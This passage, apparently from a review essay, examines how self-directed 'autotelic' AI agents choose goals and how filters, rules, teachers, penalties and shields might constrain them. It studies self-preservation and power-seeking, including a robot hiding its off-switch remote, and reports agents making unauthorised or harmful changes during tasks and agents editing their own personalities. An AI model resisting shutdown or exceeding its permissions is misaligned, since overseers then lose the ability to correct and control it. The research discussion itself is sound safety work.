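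Most autotelic agents don't choose at random, and their selectors may favour the goals that a filter misses. An unusual goal is hard to judge and also tends to leave a lot to learn. Suppose the selector is ten times as likely to pick each missed goal as each acceptable one. The missed goals' share of practice is then

(5 × 10) / (9,702 + 5 × 10) ≈ 0.5%,

and the robot practises one about once a day.

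A filter for interestingness can have the same effect. OMNI, introduced by Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune in 2023, looks for tasks on which an agent can make progress and uses a language model to judge which of them people would find interesting. This helps agents avoid trivial variations on what they can already do, but it doesn't assess whether a task is acceptable. The filter would probably accept building a tower of wine glasses and reject wiping the counter again. If such a filter kept all five bad goals but only one in ten of the acceptable ones, the bad goals would make up 0.5% of the remainder before the selector acted.

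A second value filter would help most if it made different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, it would leave an average of 0.25 bad goals but reject another 194 harmless ones. If both filters used the same language model, the second might catch only half of the bad goals the first had missed. That would leave 2.5 bad goals, and the family would still lose the extra harmless ones.

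The family could review the 293 rejected goals in about 49 minutes, at ten seconds each. Two-thirds of them would be harmless, so the family could restore 198 useful goals, perhaps including some stepping stones to better skills. But the five bad goals would be in the accepted list, which would take 27 hours to read. The filter could also correct some rejected goals, as with the chef and the stove, but a corrected goal is a new proposal and needs its own check.

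A robot that relabels its experience could produce 10,000 proposals in five days if it ran 200 episodes a day and generated ten descriptions per episode, the most that LMA3 allowed. If the filter checked all of them with the same error rates, it would let through an average of one bad description a day.

These calculations also assume that the proposals and the filter's accuracy stay the same over time. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues warn in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026) that constraints suited to an early version of an open-ended system may stop working as it evolves.

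### Rules in layers

In a July 2026 proposal, *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, Yang (2026) arranges an agent's goals in five layers. At the top is a safety constitution that the agent cannot change. Below it come the agent's founding mission, its owner's goal, an improvement objective that the agent derives from experience, and its current task. A lower layer may narrow what the higher layers allow but may not override them. If *A*₀ to *A*₄ are the sets of goals that the five layers permit, the agent may adopt only goals in

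*A*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *A*₃ ∩ *A*₄,

the goals that belong to all five sets. Adding a layer can therefore shrink the agent's choices but never enlarge them.

When the owner has not set a new goal, the agent may adopt one of its own without asking if the goal stays within the existing limits, requires no new permissions, has measurable success criteria, has a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. A change to the founding mission or the privacy policy needs the owner's approval. Software outside the agent's control enforces its permissions and refuses requests if the relevant policy is missing.

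Yang has software agents in mind, for which reversing a change often means restoring an earlier version. The condition is harder to apply in a kitchen. Taken literally, it would stop the robot from peeling a potato, because nobody can put the peel back. It might allow the robot to take a letter from the study, read it and return it to its envelope, unless the robot lacked permission to enter the study.

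The layers would also greatly restrict exploration. When idle, the agent may, for example, consolidate its memory, retry failed tasks and develop possible new skills, but only within its current mission and budget. An agent with a mission to help in the kitchen could practise chopping, but it would have no reason to arrange potatoes into constellations, as one of the island agents did with the objects it had.

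The proposal reports no implementation, so there is no evidence of how well the layers work or how many worthwhile goals they would let through. The intersection is only as reliable as the programs that decide what belongs in each set. If a language model wrongly judged that "dry the dishcloth on the hot ring" satisfies the safety constitution, the lower layers would be unlikely to catch the mistake, because drying a dishcloth is a sensible goal for a kitchen robot.

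### When principles conflict

Rules that are sensible individually can still conflict. Sermanet and colleagues recount Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, in which a robot has orders to collect fuel from a dangerous place and a rule to protect itself. Neither overrides the other, so the robot runs in circles around the fuel. It stops circling only when a person deliberately moves into danger, because the rule about protecting people outranks both.

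An agent that sets its own goals can often avoid such a deadlock by choosing a different goal. If a cooking purpose favours practising with the knife but a safety rule forbids sharp objects, the robot can wash potatoes instead. This doesn't work when doing nothing would also break a rule. Suppose the wine glass has already shattered on the floor. The rule "never leave a hazard on the floor" requires the robot to clear up the pieces, but "never touch anything sharp" forbids it. If both rules are absolute, no available goal satisfies both.

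Ranking the rules would resolve the conflict, but neither order is obviously right, since a robot that handles broken glass badly could spread it around. A weighted sum would also resolve it, but the family might never find out that there had been a conflict. Yang sets out an order of precedence for agents made by combining two parent agents, starting with the safety constitution and the owner's policy and ending with an explicit decision by the owner. An owner's decision would also be useful in the kitchen, where the robot could stay clear of the glass, warn people nearby and ask what to do.

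### Whose values count

A filter needs someone to decide what is acceptable. Sermanet and colleagues used human votes to choose the preferred labels in their benchmark, because people differ about what is undesirable. Agreeing with those labels therefore means agreeing with the view that won the vote. The researchers argue for constitutions that people can read and modify rather than a universal one, since rules have to fit different laws, cultures and institutions.

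Yang gives most of the control to the agent's owner, while Baldassarre and colleagues refer to the purposes of designers and users. But the robot may also affect other people. The handbag on the kitchen chair might belong to a guest, who had no part in setting the robot's purpose and may not know that it invents its own goals.

Even within one household, the goals that get blocked depend on how people's views are combined. Suppose each of five relatives objects to a different 2% of the robot's proposals. A majority vote would block none of them, while giving everyone a veto would block 10%. Vetoes seem better suited to privacy, because the person whose letters are involved may be the only one who objects. They would work less well for deciding what the robot should practise, since five people could easily veto most of its useful goals.

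*Position: Machine Learning Research Should Be Guided by Explicit, Pluralistic Models of Human Purpose* (2026) considers a similar question for machine learning research as a whole. It recommends updating statements of purpose through transparent processes open to the people affected, so that nobody sets values without being accountable for them. It also addresses the objections that such statements could be paternalistic or that one ideology could capture them.

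Written rules make this kind of participation easier than a learned reward does. A guest could read a page of rules on arrival and ask the family to add one about bags, but nobody can tell whether a reward network protects a handbag by reading it. Long constitutions held up better with a compromised model, but they lose some of this advantage because few guests would read hundreds of rules.

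## Can teachers and a social setting shape which goals an agent takes up?

Children acquire many of their goals from adults, who praise some of what they do, ignore the rest and suggest what to try next. Much of this happens before a child can follow written rules. Some researchers hope to influence autotelic agents in the same way.

Colas and colleagues draw on Vygotsky's idea of inner speech. A child whose parent says "look for the corners first" over a jigsaw later says it aloud when working alone, and eventually only thinks it. Colas and colleagues describe this as building an internal model of the social partner, which the child can use for advice when nobody else is there. Vygotsky thought adults helped most in the "zone of proximal development", the range of things a child can do with help but not yet alone.

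### What a teachable agent needs

Sigaud and colleagues propose that an agent choose its own goals while teaching influences the choice. They argue that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous, but one that needed instructions at every step would hardly be autonomous. They model this on guided play, in which an adult joins in a child's own explorations. Education researchers they cite consider guided play more effective than direct instruction or leaving the child alone.

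Their checklist for teachable agents has 19 properties. Four concern learning alone, such as building complex skills from simpler ones. Seven concern learning from other people, including understanding language, noticing when someone is teaching, inferring what the teacher wants and internalising the teacher's signals. Four concern the tutor, who keeps the learner motivated, sets tasks in the zone of proximal development, gives demonstrations designed to teach, and tracks what the learner can do. The last four cover communication between the two, through words and gestures or through actions. The most teachable agent they examined had eleven properties fully and one in part, but it could not understand language or recognise that someone was teaching it.

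That agent also pursued every suggestion at once. Sigaud and colleagues want future agents to weigh a tutor's goals against their own, which would make some agents more teachable than others, as with children. The kitchen robot could then turn down a toddler's suggestion to throw the wine glass, but it could also turn down a parent's suggestion to practise something other than opening the handbag. Human tutors face the same difficulty. In a study of 30 children building a block pyramid, the tutor intervened mostly to keep the children working on the pyramid instead of their own projects.

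### Suggesting a goal just out of reach

In *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022), a simulated partner taught GANGSTR, the agent with eleven properties, to arrange five blocks with a robot arm. A goal specifies, for each of the ten pairs of blocks, whether the two are close together, whether the first is above the second, and whether the second is above the first. These 30 yes-or-no facts have 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations, of which roughly 70,000 are physically possible.

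The agent begins with random movements and records every arrangement it produces. The partner has a map of all the arrangements, which links any two that differ by moving a single block. In a teaching episode, the partner picks an arrangement the agent has already produced, such as a tower of three, that is linked to one it hasn't. If the agent builds it, the partner suggests the neighbour, a tower of four. If the agent then fails, it stores the pair of goals. When it is alone, it spends half its episodes rehearsing stored pairs and the other half on goals it discovered itself.

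Without a partner, the agent never discovered towers of four or five blocks. It found some other arrangements by chance, such as two separate towers of two, but didn't learn to reproduce them reliably until the partner began suggesting them. Teaching in just 0.1% of episodes made a significant difference, and with 0.2% the agent discovered all eleven types of arrangement in the test. Agents that had a partner in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than one that had a partner in every episode. Choosing goals by learning progress or uncertainty did not work as well as having a partner.

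Rehearsal makes this small amount of teaching effective. At 0.2%, the partner takes part in one episode in 500, but while the agent still has failed suggestions stored, it rehearses them in half of the other episodes. The partner's suggestions therefore take up about half of all practice. Agents that received the same amount of teaching but did not rehearse struggled.

A busy family could therefore influence the robot a lot with little effort, but so could a visitor. If a guest's child suggested a tower of wine glasses and the robot failed to build it, the robot would store the idea and keep trying after the child went home. The partner in the experiment also had no reason to discourage any goal, since Akakzia and colleagues wanted the agent to master every possible arrangement. The experiment is good evidence that a teacher can add goals to an agent's repertoire, but it did not test whether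 a teacher can keep a goal out. The agent still chose freely among everything it had discovered during half of its time alone.

### Naming some outcomes and not others

IMAGINE's partner influenced the agent's goals by describing what the agent had done. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) investigated how much such a partner should say. Their agent explored the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text-only simulated house where it could boil or freeze water, for example. After each episode, a partner named the outcomes it considered relevant from a list of 14. The agent added these to its own list of goals, from which it chose what to practise.

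The researchers compared this selective partner with one that named every outcome and with a setup that had no descriptions. They also varied how the agent practised. The table gives average scores out of 100 over ten runs. The hard goals required the agent to obtain water first.

| Partner's descriptions and agent's practice | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant outcomes only | 71.9 | 50.5 |
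| Every outcome | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No descriptions | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Relevant outcomes only, without extra replay of rare goals | 50.3 | 17.2 |
| Relevant outcomes only, with a preference for goals of medium difficulty and further exploration afterwards | 87.3 | 76.4 |

The partner that named everything gave the agent about 50,000 goals, many of them trivial variations such as containers inside other containers. An agent choosing among them at random would pick one of the 14 goals relevant to the partner about once in 3,600 tries. The researchers stopped these runs halfway, at 400,000 steps, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The score also covers only the relevant goals, and the agent may have learned some of the others.

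Even with a selective partner, the agent had to replay rare goals more often than their share of its memories. In 800,000 random steps, it found the freezer open and empty 4,975 times but saw water in a running sink only 68 times. Replaying memories in proportion to these counts would have meant hardly ever learning from the sink. The agent therefore first picked a goal, with equal chances for each, and then an episode to learn from. This method also magnifies a partner's mistakes. If the partner once named "wine glass in pieces" by accident, bringing the list to 15 goals, that one episode would supply the successful examples for a fifteenth of the agent's replay, the same share as all the episodes of opening the freezer.

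Here the partner restricted the agent's goals, because an outcome that it never named could not become a goal. IMAGINE could swap words to form goals that its partner had never named, but this agent could not invent goals. Teodorescu and colleagues see that as a shortcoming and say that a truly open-ended agent should create new goals from its past achievements. Adding that ability would weaken the restriction.

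Another version of the agent received its goals from outside. These were the 14 relevant goals plus 100 impossible ones involving substances with made-up names. It scored 67.7, not significantly worse than the agent with a selective partner. Pursuing the impossible goals still led it to try varied things, and it learned from the partner's descriptions of what happened.

### Learning from demonstrations

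A teacher can also show the agent what to do. Sigaud and colleagues explain that standard methods either put the demonstrator's recorded movements into the learner's memory or train the learner to copy them. Both assume that teacher and learner have similar bodies and see the scene similarly, which is unlikely for a parent and a one-armed robot. Children tend not to copy this way. In the pyramid study, no child blindly matched the tutor's actions, and they imitated only what they could already do fairly well. Sigaud and colleagues suggest that agents should likewise work out the demonstrator's goal and find their own way to reach it.

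This makes demonstrations more widely useful but can leave out how the goal should be reached. A parent might carry the wine glass slowly, with both hands, to show that it needs care. If the robot infers only "glass on the shelf", it doesn't learn to handle the glass carefully.

*The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes a learner that also chooses its teachers. Based on its recent progress, it decides which task to practise, whether to explore alone or imitate someone, and when and whom to ask for help. That should make good use of teachers' time, but the robot would keep returning to the person it learns from fastest, who may not have the best judgment about what it should learn.

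### Rewards after the teacher leaves

A reinforcement learner taught by praise may abandon the behaviour once the praise stops. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) demonstrated this in a simulated five-by-five grid. A caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square, and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. Reaching a square four steps away therefore gave a total of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 with the caregiver present, but −0.18 without. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the learner soon stopped reaching the square, because turning on the spot carried no penalty and its best policy was now never to step forward.

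The researchers then gave the learner a second network, which it trained to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. The learner's total reward became

*U* = *R*e + *P* × *R*s + (1 − *P*) × *R*i,

where *R*e is the cost of moving, *R*s is the caregiver's reward, *R*i is the predicted reward, and *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this addition, the learner reached the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also go on learning. After training in grids with one obstacle, it practised in grids with five, using only its own predictions, and did about as well as a learner that still received the real rewards. Judging whether a single step deserves a reward is easier than planning a whole route, so the predictions can hold up in places where the policy needs more practice.

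In another test, a boulder blocked a second player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when that player reached its goal. Here too, the learner kept helping after the caregiver left, moving boulders out of the way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that rewarding the learner as soon as it clears the path, which might seem more natural, would teach it that moving boulders is the goal.

The more teaching the learner received, the better it lasted. Each doubling of the number of rewards cut the prediction error about tenfold. When the network had only a twelfth of the usual data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached fewer goals. It had learned to move in loops that the network mistakenly scored highly. A family could not detect this problem from a robot's internal reward, because the reward would be rising.

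Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that a learner is ready for independence when

∂*B*/∂*n* < ∂*C*/∂*n*,

where *n* is the amount of feedback so far, *B* is the benefit of more accurate internal rewards and *C* is the cost of giving feedback. In other words, teaching should stop when a little more of it would cost more than it was worth. They acknowledge that an individual learner can only weakly estimate the benefit, because it doesn't know what situations it will face.

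The experiment shows that a learner can keep a taught goal after its teacher is gone, at least in a small grid. However, the learner did not choose among goals of its own, and the caregiver only rewarded it, so there was no prohibition to internalise. A robot with many goals would also have other rewards, such as for novelty or progress, that could outweigh what it learned from its caregiver.

### Norms that nobody states

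Experiments with prohibitions have been less encouraging. In *NormGym* (2026), agents have to complete a task while following an unstated norm, though they can observe public signals of sanctions. On a familiar layout, two versions of a standard reinforcement learner completed the task in 100% and 98.3% of episodes, but completed it while following the norm in only 6.7% and 8.7%.

The researchers then added a penalty of 20 for violating the norm and 5 for a collision, compared with a reward of 10 for each advance towards the goal. Task success fell to 10.7% and 16.0%, and success within the norm rose only to 8.0% and 12.7%. Most of the few remaining successes respected the norm. Because both penalties changed together, the test can't show which one contributed more to the drop in task success.

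Language models know a lot about human customs, and *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether they can also learn customs they have never read about. A newcomer joins a group of debating agents and has to work out a hidden norm before it can see the others' reasoning. Agents that relied on memory alone consistently failed to learn novel norms, even when they ran on frontier models, so the researchers tried adding modules designed to recognise norms. Households have many customs that a language model won't have read about, such as a family's understanding that nobody touches a bag left on a particular chair.

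### Unreliable teachers

In most of these experiments, the teacher is a program that gives consistent feedback meant to help the agent. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead models a group of evaluators who may be unreliable, including some who reward whatever the agent already prefers. In the kitchen, this might be a guest who applauds everything the robot does. The paper's remedy is to give the agent an occasional signal from a more trustworthy source. This signal is too infrequent for the agent to learn its behaviour from, so the agent uses it to check which evaluators to trust. Someone still has to supply that source, and it has to cover the behaviour that matters.

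Colas and colleagues also argue that autotelic agents should test the cultural knowledge they learn from people through their own experiments, revise it and negotiate the changes with others. That would help a robot recover from bad teaching. But it could also lead the robot to test good teaching in dangerous ways, such as by putting a cloth on a hot stove ring to see whether it catches fire.

### When the other members are agents

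An agent's social setting may also consist mostly of other agents. On Moltbook, a discussion site launched in January 2026, AI agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents have a persona, which is a short description of their character and interests. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the activity of 148,000 agents over the site's first month. It compared how similar in meaning each agent's posts were to its persona before and after its most upvoted post. Of the 9,214 agents with enough data, 71% moved further from their personas, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

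Feng and colleagues conclude that social rewards draw agents away from their stated identities, but their evidence is weak. They had no comparison group, and the similarity between agents' personas and their posts and comments was falling anyway, from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by its seventh. The personas had little influence to begin with, since pairing them at random with other agents' posts and comments gave a median similarity of 0.491. A craze for trading tokens also produced 57% of all posts, and 96% of those on 9 February. If an agent joined the craze after writing its most popular post, the upvotes would seem to have caused its drift even if they had no effect.

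Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested the influence of votes more directly. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and picked out the most and least popular 30% of each group. If votes mattered, the next group should be closer in meaning to the popular posts and further from the unpopular ones. They measured this as

*NP* = Δ*bottom* − Δ*top*,

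where each Δ is the change in distance from the unpopular or popular posts. If the next group were 0.05 closer to the popular posts and 0.02 further from the unpopular ones, *NP* would be 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07. The actual values centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote later either.

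This is the better test of social influence, although it needs at least 20 posts per agent, and agents in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven on average. The two results are compatible if agents drift from their personas for reasons other than votes. Both studies measure what agents write about, which is at best a rough guide to their goals. Some of the content may not have been the agents' own idea. Feng and colleagues cite an analysis that traced many of Moltbook's viral episodes to people.

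The agents did object to some behaviour. Of 886 posts discussing the token messages in communities devoted to other subjects, 305 were complaints. But in a case described in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), an agent started a thread on destroying human civilisation, with practical steps, and later participants neither corrected nor reported it. That is a single case, and other research cited by Feng and colleagues found that agents were more likely to post warnings in reply to posts containing actionable instructions. Attention on the site could still encourage harmful behaviour. *Agents in the Wild* found that adversarial posts, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, received six times as much engagement as normal ones.

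Groups of agents may be easier to influence in other settings. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which small, committed minorities of language-model agents overturned a group's established conventions. On Moltbook, however, an agent's own instructions seem to matter more than the other agents around it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's behaviour there depends mainly on a configuration file describing its character. Agents with permission to edit that file have changed their own personalities, and some became hostile. A family whose robot mixed with other agents would therefore have good reason to let only family members edit the robot's file.

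## Do permitted goals ensure acceptable behaviour and skills?

Even if all the limits described so far work and the kitchen robot only sets itself goals the family would approve, it can still break the wine glass while putting a mug on the shelf. It may also adopt an intermediate goal, such as staying switched on, because that helps with many approved goals. Its practice could also teach it to open a handbag, although that was never on the list.

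In tests, computer agents have often completed harmless tasks in harmful ways. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, gave coding agents ordinary requests, each paired with a hidden test for one kind of damage. One request was for a script that appended one file to another and could safely run more than once. The agent met the second condition by emptying the source file. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage being tested for. The researchers built the benchmark from tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so these rates aren't typical.

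*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks, also designed around traps. In 12.8% of the runs that satisfied the user's goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised. The figure is 4.1% without ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the scoring counted the goal as satisfied whatever the agent did. Models with similar success rates made unauthorised changes at very different rates. DeepSeek V3.2 made them in 23.9% of all its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

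People supplied the goals in both tests, so agents that don't invent their own goals can also have this problem. But an autotelic agent may pursue hundreds of goals a day with nobody checking the results.

### Damage on the way to a goal

A side effect is a disruption that the goal does not require. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents during evaluation rather than training. Work on training agents to avoid side effects is older and comes from reinforcement learning.

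Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast an agent that breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only the vase was avoidable. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

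*r* − *β* *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *r* is the reward for the goal, *s* is the state the agent has brought about, *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures the difference between them, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where the sum runs over every state *x* in the set of states *S*, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent has put out of reach.

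In a toy kitchen, the mug is on the counter or the shelf, the wine glass is at the front, at the back or broken, and a potato is whole or cut, giving 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 states. The robot can move things back and forth but can't mend a broken glass or a cut potato. With everything intact, it can reach all 12 states. Once the glass is broken, it can reach only four, so it has lost eight of the 12 and *d* = 0.67. Moving the glass to the back loses no states, so *d* = 0.

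Suppose getting the mug onto the shelf earns 1, and moving the glass aside first takes extra time, which reduces the reward by 0.1. Without a penalty, the robot earns 1 by knocking the glass over and 0.9 by moving it. With *β* = 1, knocking it over earns only 0.33, and the designers don't have to tell the robot that glasses matter.

The measure also accounts for how much damage the robot does. Some earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so they gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the toy kitchen had two wine glasses, the penalty would be 0.67 for breaking one and 0.89 for breaking both.

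The choice of baseline can give the robot a reason to behave badly. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalised for every irreversible change, including a person eating dinner, so it has a reason to take the plate away. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, agents with this baseline removed sushi from a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is the kitchen as it would have been had the robot never acted, a robot that rescues a falling glass continues to be penalised because the glass is intact. It can end the penalty by dropping the glass after receiving its reward.

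Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and follow both possibilities forward to include delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability produced the desired behaviour in all three small grid worlds they used for comparison. It can still fail when doing nothing is itself destructive. In their example, an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

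The exact method requires knowing how easily the agent can get from every state to every other, which is impractical beyond such small worlds. The weight *β* is also hard to choose. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent could not see. A family has no such score, and a robot that invents goals needs a weight that suits goals nobody has thought of yet. The penalty also cannot replace a limit on goals. If the robot earned 1 for the goal "glass in pieces", it would still gain 0.33 overall with *β* = 1.

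### Shields and restraining bolts

A shield is stricter than a penalty for harms that people can name in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield as a separate program that either gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Designers compute the shield beforehand from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The model lets the shield plan ahead, for example by making a car brake long before it reaches a cliff.

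A shield doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to achieve, so it suits an agent whose goals nobody can predict. It could stop the kitchen robot from putting a cloth on a hot ring whether the robot was cleaning, cooking or making patterns. But it can only enforce rules that someone has written, and its guarantee holds only where its model of the kitchen is accurate. If the model leaves out that a ring stays hot after someone turns it off, the shield will let the robot put a cloth on the ring while it's still hot.

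Guaranteeing safety can also restrict an agent more than necessary. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain that a classical shield blocks any action with any chance of leading to disaster, and may therefore block most actions. Allowing a small risk creates another problem. Suppose half of all days are potato days and half are carrot days, and a fast way of chopping causes an accident 20% of the time. The family accepts a 10% risk on an average day. Chopping fast only on potato days meets that limit, as does chopping fast only on carrot days, but doing both raises the risk to 20%. On a potato day, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done with carrots, so to guarantee safety it has to block some robots that were within the limit.

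Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can both guarantee such a limit and allow every safe policy. Their best practical shields are restrictive at first and allow more as they collect records of the agent's behaviour, though this may take many records.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to influence an agent with rewards instead of blocking its actions. A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, monitors the agent and adds a reward when the agent's behaviour satisfies rules written in a logic that can express order and time. The bolt can use information that the agent lacks. In the paper's example, a robot serving at a party learns to bring people drinks and snacks, while the bolt tracks guests' ages and what each has received. The rules are to serve everyone exactly one drink and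 one snack, and never to give alcohol to minors. The robot also receives its progress on each rule from the bolt, because otherwise it could not act differently before and after serving someone.

In the kitchen, this separation would let a family add a rule about whose bag is on the chair, even if the robot's own goals refer only to positions. However, the agent learns to conform only "as much as possible", so a bolt is a form of shaping. The bolt's designers also have to know roughly how large the agent's other rewards are, and these may change as the agent learns if it computes its own rewards for novelty or progress.

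### Goals that help with other goals

A robot that wants a mug on a high shelf may first adopt the intermediate goal of moving a chair closer to the counter. Some intermediate goals are useful for so many purposes that people can predict them without knowing what an agent ultimately wants. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies.

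In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent with a goal that extends into the future is usually more likely to achieve it if the agent still exists, still has that goal, and has more resources and better technology. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Even an agent that cared only about calculating digits of pi would have these reasons to preserve itself and its goal and to seek resources and technology. Current kitchen robots lack advanced technology, and Bostrom notes that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for such agents.

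Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), formalises the idea. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and its central theorems show that in many environments, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions. For example, the robot might be able to either accept being switched off at five o'clock, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then bring about any one of three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is optimal in three cases out of four.

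The theorems require an environment that offers more options of a similar kind on one side of the choice than on the other. The basic version assumes that the agent acts optimally, though Turner extends it to other ways of making decisions. The theorems also count reward functions by shuffling rewards among outcomes and giving every arrangement equal weight. Designers and goal generators don't pick goals by shuffling, so "most reward functions" need not include most of the goals an actual agent has. For example, if every permitted goal is something like "counter clear at five o'clock", a robot that has finished its task loses nothing by being switched off.

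The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considers an agent whose desires are unknown, using decision theory. He finds that randomly chosen desires would bias the agent towards preserving those desires, towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping more choices open for later, but finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concludes that the thesis gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

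### Many short goals instead of one lasting goal

These arguments usually concern an agent with one lasting goal. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) observe that AI safety research has mostly assumed systems tied to a single objective, whereas open-ended search rewards something only indirectly related to what its designers hope for. They think this indirect link may make open-ended systems harder to control.

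The kitchen robot's goals last a few minutes each. Suppose dragging a chair to the counter takes four minutes and saves the robot half a minute on every later goal. The chair isn't worth fetching for a single goal, but over 200 goals it saves 100 minutes, so a robot that planned for the whole day would fetch it. The same calculation applies to hiding the remote control that switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to do either therefore depends on whether any part of it plans across goals.

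In many autotelic agents, no part plans for later goals. The policy is trained to reach the current goal, and a selector that uses recent learning progress picks whichever goal has been improving fastest. Such an agent could still have a reason to avoid being switched off in the middle of an episode, but not so that it can pursue later goals. Having another goal to move on to may even make an agent less likely to keep working on a finished one. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips and then keeps gathering resources to check its count, though only while no other action has higher expected value. An agent that starts a new goal as soon as its achievement function returns 1 has little reason to keep checking.

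Other designs do have a lasting objective. A selector trained to maximise the robot's total competence over a year would favour anything that let the robot practise for longer, and a built-in need to keep the battery charged never expires. Language-model agents can write themselves plans that outlive a single goal, as the island agents could with their notes. The old argument applies to the objective that links these agents' goals, even if every goal on the list is harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests restricting an AI system to planning over a short horizon so that it is less able to form complex and dangerous plans. This would make it harder for the kitchen robot to learn slow tasks such as baking bread.

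Another approach is to penalise gains in power directly. In attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced, designers give the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. The agent doesn't try to earn these rewards but pays for changing how much of them it could earn:

*R*AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

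Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could earn on extra reward *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, ∅ means doing nothing, and *λ* is the weight. Suppose the robot could earn 4, 3 and 3 on three extra rewards after doing nothing, and 5, 4 and 5 after hiding the remote control. The total change is 4, which is 0.4 of the original 10, so with *λ* = 0.67 the penalty is about 0.27. Relative reachability would not penalize this action, because it counts only losses.

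Five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect in one test, pushing a crate into a corner. But the basic version failed a test with an off switch because it compared outcomes only one step ahead, so most of the benefit of disabling the switch was not penalised. *Be Considerate* (2021) reports that later work succeeded with a single learned reward function in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method offers no principled way to choose *λ* for a desired level of safety and no guarantee about how often violations occur.

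Penalising gains in what an agent can do is a particular problem for autotelic agents, because the purpose of letting them set their own goals is to broaden their abilities. The penalty would discourage a robot from opening a drawer full of tools as well as from hiding the remote control, since both increase what it can do.

### Skills beyond the permitted list

Suppose the robot's selector may choose only from a list of thirty approved goals, which doesn't include "handbag open", but its policy accepts any arrangement of objects as a goal. The robot attempts 200 goals a day, and in 3% of the attempts its arm accidentally pulls the handbag open. Hindsight relabelling turns those six daily episodes into successes at "handbag open", so after a month the policy has trained on 180 of them. The robot can therefore learn the skill even though its selector can't choose to practise it. If someone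 later changes the selector or enters the goal directly, the skill may be ready to use.

Designers can close this route by discarding every relabelled goal that isn't on the list, but this reduces the training data. If 40% of failed attempts end in unlisted outcomes, the robot loses 40% of what it could have learned from failure. The check also covers only the name of the outcome, not the movements that led to it. If "keys on the counter" is an approved goal and the keys are in the handbag, opening the handbag becomes part of an approved skill.

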